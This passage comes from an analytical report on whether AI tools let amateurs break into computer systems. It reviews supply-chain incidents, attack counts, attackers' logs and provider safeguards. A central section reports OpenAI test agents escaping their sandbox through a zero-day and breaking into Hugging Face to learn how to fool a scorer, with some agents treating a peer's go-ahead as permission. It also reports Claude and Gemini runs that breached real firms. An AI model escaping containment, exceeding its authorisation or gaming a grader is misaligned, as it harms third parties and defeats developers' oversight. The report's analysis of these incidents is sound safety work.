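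There is some reason to think people would try. The Discord group was so interested in unreleased models that it tried to get access to one on the day it was announced. But most of the attackers in the case reports looked for weak victims rather than famous ones. The firewall attacker gave up on well-kept systems, and the ShinyHunters member who searched 1.8 million apps was looking for any credentials that worked. An amateur who wants money has easier targets than OpenAI, and one who wants free use of a model can look for a careless customer's key. Fear of arrest must also deter many people. Developers don't publish counts of failed attempts by amateurs, so the number could be in the dozens or the thousands.

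OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 breach, which shows that the public doesn't always hear about successful attacks. Similarly, KQED, a public broadcaster in California, points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed AI models escaping from test systems, but other developers may have had such failures without disclosing them. California law makes some break-ins harder to hide by requiring hacked companies to reveal data breaches. A company could probably keep quiet about a theft of only research notes more easily than a theft of customers' personal details.

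Amateurs, however, are less likely than spies to keep a success secret. The boy who attacked Kaikatsu Club announced it in advance, TeamPCP gave an interview, and the Discord group demonstrated its access to a journalist. The public would therefore probably hear about many amateur break-ins, but might not learn that an amateur was responsible. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. An investigator may attribute skilful work in the logs to a professional when an amateur used an AI agent to do it.

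The assumption that frontier developers are typical targets is the weakest of the three. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people from US intelligence to protect them from foreign spies. It also quotes the head of the security company Strider, who says that large technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. A company preparing for that kind of opponent should be able to stop most amateurs. Amateurs who fail against OpenAI every time could still succeed against a small manufacturer that hasn't updated its software for a year. The TanStack attack and Hacktron's test show that it is possible to get into the developers' systems, but the attack came through a supplier and the test required professionals.

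A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that 200 amateurs have seriously tried to get into a frontier developer. If AI does let amateurs break into ordinary companies, assume that each of the 200 had a 1% chance against these better-defended ones, and that half of any successes would become known as the work of an amateur. The chance of hearing about none is

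(1 − 0.01 × 0.5)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If AI doesn't help that much, assume that the amateurs had no chance, so hearing nothing was certain. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that AI lets amateurs break into ordinary companies at

0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 1) ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

With 20 attempts instead of 200, the chance of hearing of no break-ins is 90%, and the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. The absence of known break-ins is therefore only weak evidence unless many people have tried.

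It's also debatable whether amateurs have already broken into AI companies. If TeamPCP's members are as unskilled as their spokesperson implied, near-amateurs have stolen credentials from OpenAI and code from Mistral. The Discord group gained access to a restricted model, though through a vendor and with a contractor's help. The claim that there have been no amateur break-ins is true only if "amateur" means someone with no relevant skill and "break-in" means getting directly into the developer's own systems.

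### Do the suppliers' breaches show that hacking has become easy?

One could also argue in the opposite direction, that AI must have made hacking easy because attackers breached so many AI suppliers so quickly. In a few months of 2026, they got into LiteLLM, Mercor and the unnamed vendor in the GTG-50020 case, and many other companies installed infected software.

This argument relies on counting the same event several times. The stolen GitHub key led to the malicious versions of Trivy, which led in turn to the incidents involving LiteLLM, Mercor and, in part, Mythos Preview. So four of the year's best-known incidents in the AI industry began with one weakness in a free security scanner. The police estimate of 1,000 compromised organisations has the same problem, since a supply-chain attacker can reach hundreds of victims by tampering with one popular package. These figures are a reasonable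 measure of the damage, but not of how many people now have the skill to cause it.

Supply-chain attacks are also older than AI tools. Ben Read of the security firm Wiz told Forbes that these were classic examples and that such compromises are "not uncommon". The victims' habits explain much of the attacks' success, because a company that installs new versions of packages as soon as they appear will install a malicious one whether or not AI helped to write it. AI companies may have contributed to this by encouraging everyone to write software faster. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's researchers think AI assistants have probably led programmers to give less attention to the packages they use. If so, AI has made some break-ins easier by weakening the targets, even where it didn't make the attackers more skilled.

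The attackers were not clearly amateurs either. GTG-50020 had some history of crime before it targeted AI companies, and Lapsus$ picked its victim and knew how to use another group's attack. TeamPCP is the only attacker whose own account suggests limited skill, and the most important unknown about its use of AI is whether its members could have obtained the Trivy key without the agent. AI made the whole series of break-ins possible if they could not have, but it only brought the attacks forward if they could have got the key themselves in a few more days.

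## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. People chose the victims in the attacks on AI companies described so far, but nobody had picked Hugging Face as a target or asked for an attack on it. The public evidence is unusually detailed because both companies have published long accounts and outside researchers have read many of the agents' own records.

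### A hacking test that spread to another company

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, so that it could measure the most the models could do. An internal research prototype that the company never planned to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, also took part.

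OpenAI meant to keep the test off the internet, but the agents got online through a zero-day in a service it used to download software. From 9 July they searched external systems for anything that might help with the test. They got into Hugging Face using exposed login details and further zero-days in how Hugging Face processed data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) says the agents first ran commands there on 11 July. By the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

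Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The August timeline dates OpenAI's alarm to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a group of research machines.

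The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. A criminal with the same access might have encrypted the servers and demanded a ransom. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the only customer content the agents reached was a set of test solutions stored in five datasets. They also took passwords and keys for internal systems, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. One of its engineers noted that the agents sent destructive commands to its cloud systems only as simulations, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

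### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. The agents rarely gave up, and when they ran out of legitimate ideas, they looked for ways to cheat. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

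In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face described the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to work out the answers within four hours, without Hugging Face. But they had read that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

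About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work themselves. Some looked for flaws, others for passwords, and others coordinated the group, though they often got in one another's way. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from a period of roughly 108 hours, which gives an average of

17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour.

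Most of these actions failed. Hugging Face says the weaknesses were of familiar kinds that a capable human could have found. It also says the agents tried far more routes than a person would and replaced failed ones faster. Thezvi criticizes Hugging Face for not having already fixed weaknesses of a kind it knew about. Hugging Face has skilled engineers, but the attack doesn't show that the agents could have broken into a fully hardened target.

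The break-in provides some of the evidence about active defenders that the tests on practice networks lacked. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, mostly over a weekend, before the defenders removed them. That was enough time for an attacker to copy files and leave, but one who needed to stay hidden for a month would have failed. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower.

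### The disclosures by Anthropic and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The later Anthropic assessment mentioned above covers four cases.

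Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a success rate, because most of the runs presumably never tried to attack anything outside the exercise. In one run that did, a research model failed to reach its assigned target, scanned roughly 9,000 other possible targets, and broke into one company. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Opus 4.7, an older model, continued even after recognising that its target was real.

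Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public website in the other two. It stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. Google had known since July. Willison (2026) notes that Google told reporters the break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, and that it confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

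Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, was involved in the cases at Anthropic and Google and in similar ones at Meta and OpenAI. Irregular says a single problem with its test environment caused them all. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the public should see them as one supplier's mistake in leaving an internet connection open, not as four companies losing control of their models. That argument doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents there had to exploit a zero-day to get online.

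### Did the AI act on its own?

Journalists and researchers disagree about how to describe these events. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) both make the model the culprit in their headlines. Chan's headline is misleading because Claude had an open connection and nothing to break out of. Willison files all such cases under "accidental cyberattacks", which draws attention to the people running the tests.

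Those people made several choices that led to the Hugging Face attack. They gave the models a hacking task, reduced their refusals and supplied a lot of computing power. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The company later calculated that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

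OpenAI had warnings too. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the download service, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes the harsher claim that OpenAI saw models escaping in May and let the evaluation run. By OpenAI's account, the May activity occurred during training, and the managers who dealt with the July crash didn't know what it meant. If so, the problem was more a failure to pass on information than a decision to accept the risk.

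Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. ExploitGym requires only an exploit of one specified flaw. The researcher Alexander Barry made this point, and Thezvi cites it to argue that the agents weren't simply following instructions. The agents' written reasoning supports this argument. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but gave its goal as a reason to continue. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents all worked under the same reduced safeguards, so the safeguards alone can't explain why only some joined.

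OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident as a security problem and now also sees it as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developers did not intend. The two descriptions are compatible, because people created the conditions and could have stopped the attack, while the agents chose the victim and the methods. "On its own" is a fair phrase for an attack that no human directed, but it shouldn't suggest that the agents had turned against their developers, since most of what they did was aimed at passing a test. This doesn't settle who is legally liable.

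Thezvi also reports that many people dismiss the incident as a marketing stunt. That explanation is hard to believe, because Hugging Face had found the attack and gone to the police before OpenAI said anything. METR and Redwood also took no payment for their investigation. But they depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, nearly all of which came from a single week, and they didn't check OpenAI's account of the security failures.

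### What an amateur would still lack

OpenAI's staff gave the agents no advice on breaking into Hugging Face, so the staff's hacking skill contributed nothing to the attack. An amateur with the same models and computers could presumably have started the same process. The case is stronger evidence than RAND's retest that a model can replace its operator's expertise, because the target was a working company with defenders. But an amateur would normally have had a weaker model with stronger safeguards, and much less money.

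The stronger model, an internal prototype, probably made the biggest difference. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, which leaves most of the rest to the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits, but they could read what other agents had posted, so this doesn't show that they could have broken in without the stronger model.

The safeguards on public models would also be an obstacle. Anthropic says the ones on its models would have blocked what Claude did to the three organisations, though it is judging its own product. AISI had a similar incident in July, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations without success. It says that nobody can buy those models in the form it tested, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

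OpenAI describes the computing power only as "substantial". For a rough idea of the cost, suppose that each of the 700 agents that joined the attack used $85 worth, the price of one of AISI's full-length attempts with Opus 4.6. The total would be

700 × $85 = $59,500.

The true cost could be several times higher, because the agents that drove the incident used an exceptional amount of reasoning. Few amateurs could afford that, although some criminals could, and a thief with stolen API keys could charge it to someone else. Someone who set out to break into Hugging Face would also need to spend less, because they wouldn't have to escape OpenAI's test environment or try for days to fool a scorer, as the agents did.

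The Anthropic and Google cases are closer to what an amateur might do. Opus 4.7 was available to the public, and it got into a real organisation without finding any complex flaw. It ran without the public version's filters but still had its safety training. When a victim is poorly protected, the model's safeguards may be a bigger obstacle to an amateur than the limits of its ability.

### How long the gap might last

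An amateur's disadvantage shrinks as public models catch up with unreleased ones and open-weight models catch up with both. Open-weight models matter most because no provider supervises their use. OpenAI wrote in August that many other companies' models, including open ones, would "soon" be as capable as those in the incident. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has some interest in stressing the danger of open ones. Thezvi expected similarly strong open models within a year. Willison thought in July that the open-weight Kimi K3 could already compete with the best closed models, though he was judging its general ability, not its hacking ability.

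AISI compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's public models. As a rough estimate, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and, judging by the age of Opus 4.5, about seven months behind on long attacks like this one.

The lag between unreleased and public models is harder to estimate. If GPT-5.6 Sol would have been good enough for the attack, there was no lag, because it came out in the month of the break-in. If the attack required the stronger prototype, the next candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September, two months later. Adding the two lags gives

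0 + 4 = 4 months at the shortest, or November 2026, and

2 + 7 = 9 months at the longest, or April 2027.

If the shorter estimate is right, an open-weight model with the necessary skill may already exist. The longer estimate assumes that GPT-6 Astra is at least as capable at hacking as the prototype, which seems likely because OpenAI said before Astra's release that models of its class might have critical cyber capabilities. Both estimates also assume that open-weight models keep up their earlier pace, but these models could take longer to match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

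Skill may not be enough, however. METR and Redwood call the prototype the "highly-persistent internal model", and its refusal to give up was one of the main causes of the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible, so a later model could be just as skilled but abandon an attack sooner. An amateur could partly offset this by telling the agent to keep going, as one of the penetration testers did.

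## What counts and logs of real attacks show

Individual cases can show how an attack happened, but not how common such attacks are or whether amateurs are behind more of them. Counts of reported attacks cover many more attackers in much less detail. The logs that some attackers left behind fall in between. They record dozens of sessions by people who didn't expect anyone to read the logs.

### A record of 289 reported attacks

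Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built a public record called *AI Hacking Incidents* to find out how much attackers use AI. He introduces it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023. Miessler takes the attacks from reports by AI providers, security firms, governments and the press, and grades the evidence that the attacker used AI.

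He grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator said, with evidence such as recovered prompts, that the attacker used AI. In another 110, the evidence is strong but indirect, such as code that looks as if a model wrote it. The remaining 33 are only suspected. Two or more independent publishers reported 57 of the cases (20%), so a "confirmed" case can rest on one company's account of its own customers.

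AI only assisted a person in 197 of the 289 recorded cases. In the other 92, it did some of the attacking itself, semi-autonomously in 67 and on its own in 25.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The share nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Reports of AI merely assisting someone rose much more slowly, from 67 to 98. The 2026 figures are incomplete, because they were compiled with six weeks of the year left and investigators often publish months after an attack.

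### How publicity can create a trend

Miessler warns that his figures show "what got noticed and written up". Growing interest in AI attacks can raise both the number of reports and the share in which AI did the attacking, even if attackers don't change what they do. Suppose that 10,000 AI-assisted attacks take place every year and that AI does some of the attacking in 2,000 of them. In the first year, investigators publish 1% of all attacks:

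2,000 × 0.01 = 20 and 8,000 × 0.01 = 80, so the share is 20 ÷ 100 = 20%.

By the second year, attacks by AI agents are big news. Investigators publish 4% of those, but still only 1% of the rest:

2,000 × 0.04 = 80 and 8,000 × 0.01 = 80, so the share is 80 ÷ 160 = 50%.

The record would show 60% more attacks and a share two and a half times as high, although the attacks themselves were the same.

Something like this has probably affected the real figures. All five entries for February 2024 concern named hacking groups using ChatGPT, which suggests that one announcement can supply a whole month's cases. Voluntary reporting also biases the data in MIT's tracker of AI incidents, as its operators acknowledge. Investigators who know that agents leave logs are also more likely to look for them, and may now find AI in attacks that in 2024 they would have attributed to a person.

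Interest was especially high in autumn 2026. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes so many serious flaws and attacks in October that some experts called it "Black October". *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) also lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and several other organisations in one week of November, with no clear sign of AI-assisted hacking. In the same period, an unknown group infected about 178 major websites with malware that steals cryptocurrency, apparently without using AI.

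Publicity can't easily explain the count of zero for 2024, though. An AI agent breaking into a company would have been sensational news that year, so if there had been many cases, at least one should have become public. The rise is therefore probably real, but the record doesn't reliably show how large it is.

The record also includes frauds that involve no hacking, such as calls that imitate a relative's voice to fake a kidnapping. Four of its five cases from 2023 are deepfake or voice-clone frauds, and about ten of the 27 from 2024 involve deepfakes or cloned voices. Miessler counts these frauds as AI assisting a person, so including them lowers the share of attacks in which AI did the attacking. If they have become a smaller part of the record since 2024, that alone would raise that share.

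### Official observations in autumn 2026

Government agencies hear from victims directly, so what they see depends less on news coverage. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives no figure for the rise but reports the agency's explanation that attackers were combining freely available attack tools with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the change to speed, persistence and low cost. Attackers used no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

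Three weeks earlier the NCSC had sounded less certain. Its chief executive warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, because attackers may use AI in a growing share of break-ins while the total number of break-ins grows more slowly than the number of known vulnerabilities.

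Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. Because the reports cover every kind of unauthorised access, they can't have increased merely because investigators had started looking for AI, but they also can't show how much of the increase AI caused. Many of the breaches are thought to involve it. One break-in at a supplier may also lead many of its customers to file reports, as the LiteLLM attack could have done.

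The FBI warned on 13 November that hackers were using a free tool called Artex against organisations worldwide. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, Sabin reports. On 5 December the FBI also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

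John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that the companies that clean up after break-ins were stretched to capacity and that some were turning clients away. Few clients would pay for an investigation without some sign of an intruder, though worried ones may call for help sooner than they used to. Together with the Japanese figures, the demand for their help makes it likely that break-ins did increase that autumn. The agencies say little about whether the people responsible were new to hacking.

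### Free tools that run most of an attack

Artex and a similar tool called Cairn come closest to carrying out a whole attack for an amateur. The user names a target and a goal, and the tool's AI agents plan the attack, look for vulnerabilities, test possible ways in and adjust when something fails. Developers built tools of this kind for authorised security testing. Of the 154 that Miessler has counted, investigators have seen 14 in real attacks, by 26 different groups, and have tied seven to confirmed breaches. This suggests that a few popular tools account for most of the harm.

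Use of those few tools has spread quickly. According to Sabin, the security firm CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days of October. Another firm, Palo Alto Networks, linked Chinese-speaking hackers to 25 operations that used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,400 Artex installations exposed to the internet. Some of the targeted organisations may have kept the attackers out, and some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers.

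Developers can't easily take such a tool back. The Chinese security company ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI after attackers misused it, but independent copies remain, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Artex's original author may have withdrawn it too, but *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) includes interviews with several people who were still sharing it.

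ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes the tool as automating hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. That may be how it was designed, but its known users are not obviously unskilled. The FBI attributes Artex attacks to criminals and state-sponsored groups. The NCSC says these tools make a typical attacker faster and more thorough but add no new capability. However, a typical attacker already knows how to hack, so the tools could still add a great deal to an amateur's abilities.

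The tools are also easy to notice, but Hultquist points out that this may not matter if a thief can take something valuable before anyone responds. An intruder who needs three hours can succeed against a company that checks its alerts the next morning. The NCSC expects that future tools may be harder to notice.

### What the attackers' own logs show about skill

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published the broadest public study of attackers' own AI logs. Its researchers concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Unskilled attackers could make working malware, but it did little and they could barely improve it. Skilled attackers built systems for breaking into networks or for repeatedly finding zero-days.

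One of the least skilled users was building a tool to flood websites with so much traffic that they stop working. The person seemed to understand little about programming, but apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could send the traffic. The AI model produced a working tool but then began treating the requests as suspicious, and the person had to persuade it again for each repair.

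Another apparent novice hoped to earn the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. This person kept asking for serious flaws of every kind without suggesting where to look. Talos has seen many people do the same. It expects that most of their reports have little value and that the people submitting them couldn't answer a company's questions about them.

People with moderate skill got mixed results. A French-speaking operator, whom Talos rates as intermediate at running attacks but weaker at programming, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. The operator listed 9,180 systems as targets and stole files from 54 of them. A junior-to-intermediate security tester, some of whose work may have been legitimate, had AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website without a successful login. A Chinese-speaking operator's AI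 agent took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from other people's cameras but failed to take over a server.

Operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work of an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents. The toolkit could go from gathering information about a victim to establishing lasting access with no human action. The operators used it to break into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

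These findings support the view that AI mainly multiplies existing skill, but Talos judged people's skill partly from the same logs that showed how well they did. Someone whose project keeps failing looks less skilled than someone with a long list of victims, so skill and success would appear to go together even if the link were weak. The study also covers only people who exposed their files, and Talos doesn't say how many people of each skill level it found.

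One case shows how easy it is to overcount AI attacks. A Turkish-speaking operator got into torrent programs that had weak or default passwords and used their owners' computers to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, the operator was using 582 machines. The operator constantly used AI to look after servers, but none of the recovered conversations connected AI to the mining tools. A researcher who found only the AI sessions and the stolen computing power might easily have assumed that the operator had used AI to steal it.

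### Cheaper labour or less need for skill?

Anthropic's September 2026 report argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which seems to contradict Talos. But most of the report's evidence is about AI saving labour, not replacing skill. Russian spies, groups of data thieves and a hacktivist each ran campaigns that would once have needed a team, but a spy who now does the work of several colleagues was already skilled. Anthropic also picked the cases by hand, so they can't show how often such attacks happen.

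The report's argument about costs is more convincing. Anthropic says that AI makes attacks cheaper but leaves the possible reward much the same, so targets that were once not worth the trouble become profitable. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the agents in the campaign NorForge uncovered tried more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and got into about 100 companies. They used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $4 per website and $50 per break-in.

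If a person had needed a day for each website and valued that day at $200, the same campaign would have cost $240,000, or $2,400 per breach. A company whose data would sell for $500 was not worth attacking by hand, but it is worth attacking at $50 per breach. Small businesses that were safe because they weren't worth the effort lose that protection, whether the attacker is an expert or a beginner.

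Anthropic notes that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money. It adds that an attack AI carries out by itself isn't necessarily more harmful, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in the report. The rise from 16% to 45% in Miessler's record therefore shows that AI is doing more of the work, but not that attacks have become more serious by the same amount. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals.

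### A zero-day apparently written with AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case where it believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems, though the attackers still needed a valid password. They planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

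Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had a neat textbook style, many explanatory notes and an invented score for the flaw's severity. Google says it has high confidence in this conclusion, but nobody has published a conversation in which a model wrote the exploit. SiliconANGLE nevertheless reported Google's inference as "the first confirmed case of its kind". By Miessler's definitions, this type of evidence is strong rather than confirmed.

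The case provides little evidence about amateurs, because Google describes the criminals as prominent. But the case makes it more plausible that an amateur could get such an exploit from AI. The flaw was a logic bug, a kind that language models are relatively good at spotting.

### More vulnerabilities, but a steady share exploited

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to the security firm VulnCheck's figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). If AI were making exploits easy for everyone, we might expect that share to be growing.

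A steady share of a growing total is still an increase:

50,000 × 0.014 = 700 exploited flaws, and

100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400 exploited flaws.

On these rounded figures, attackers would be using about twice as many different flaws as the year before. That is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's remark in early November that exploitation had not yet risen in line with discoveries, unless the agency was looking at attacks rather than flaws, since one flaw can be used in a single break-in or in 100,000. The share of the newest flaws that are exploited could also still rise, because attackers may not start using many of the flaws from late 2026 until 2027.

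The 1.4% figure is weak evidence about amateurs in either direction. AI scanners probably find many minor flaws that no attacker would want, which lowers the share without making anyone safer. The figure also excludes stolen and guessed passwords, which several of the least skilled attackers relied on.

### Failed attempts and unknown skill

All these sources begin with an attack somebody noticed or a log somebody found. Studies of criminal forums start earlier, with people who are still asking how to begin, so they can include some who fail or lose interest. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which found that beginners had gained little from AI by mid-2026, is the best evidence of this kind. But beginners who give up usually stop posting, as do those who are arrested or who succeed and move to a private channel. The study also ended before the rise in attacks that the NCSC dates to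 September, so its beginners mostly tried AI before Artex became popular.

A few sources do record failures, but only those of attackers who also had successes.

| Attacker | Targets tried | Targets breached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist (Anthropic) | 42 organisations | at least 14 | 33% |
| Campaign found by NorForge (Forlini) | over 1,200 websites | about 100 companies | 8% |
| French-speaking thief (Cisco Talos) | 9,180 systems | 54 | 0.6% |

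The differences probably come more from how the attackers chose their targets than from their ability. The hacktivist picked specific organisations, while the thief worked through a huge list of systems that might have had one particular flaw. None of the three rates includes people who never got in anywhere.

A rise in the number of successful amateurs is impossible to interpret without knowing how many tried. Suppose 500 amateurs tried to hack a company in 2025 and 50 succeeded, and 100 succeeded in 2026. If 500 people also tried in 2026, the success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, and hacking became easier. If 2,000 tried, the rate fell to 5%, and AI may mainly have persuaded more people to try. RAND's finding that chatbots helped most with getting started is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

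The data also lack a measure of what attackers could do before they had AI. Miessler's headline counts don't sort attackers by skill, the NCSC describes what the tools do, and Talos judges people by work they did with AI's help. AI providers could fill part of this gap by publishing how many banned accounts tried to hack something and failed, and what those users seemed to know in their first sessions. Decoy systems, which Talos's Nick Biasini recommends to companies as traps for hackers' agents, could count attempts by people who never reach a real victim. But they would also record experts' automated scans and couldn't identify who was behind each attempt.

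## Who can get a capable model, and what its safeguards stop

If a model can supply the skill for an attack, whoever controls access to the model partly controls who can hack. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest models to the public with limits on hacking, and relax those limits for people who can show they do security work.

### What an ordinary account gets

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Many also run a separate program, called a classifier, that screens what users ask and can block a request or pass it to a weaker model. Providers check stored conversations for misuse and ban accounts, so a user can lose access to the model and not just a single answer.

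The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, usually send suspicious cyber requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. By default, the company also keeps conversations for 30 days to monitor them.

Passing a request to an older model limits the help a user can get, but that help may still be substantial. The older model, Opus 4.8, came out after Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges. But Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may also refuse an amateur's request.

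OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered advanced hacking requests in a test, such as requests to build a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on. When OpenAI removed the outer filters, it still answered only 2.0%, because its training led it to refuse nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less and to do better at some security tasks, answered 95%.

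OpenAI designed the test, which measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer works. It also can't show what a persistent or dishonest user would get. These limits matter more with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says it strengthened the protections in response. For an amateur with a paid account, those protections are now a bigger obstacle than the limits of the model's ability.

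### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI has two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Who is asking | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a suitable paid account | Fable 5.2, with suspicious cyber requests sent to Opus 4.8 | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| Individuals who verify their identity and win approval | Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2 for defensive work | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on some models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
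| Approved organisations | Red Team Access, for authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Daybreak Red, with fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Organisations with further approval | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | GPT-6 Cyber |

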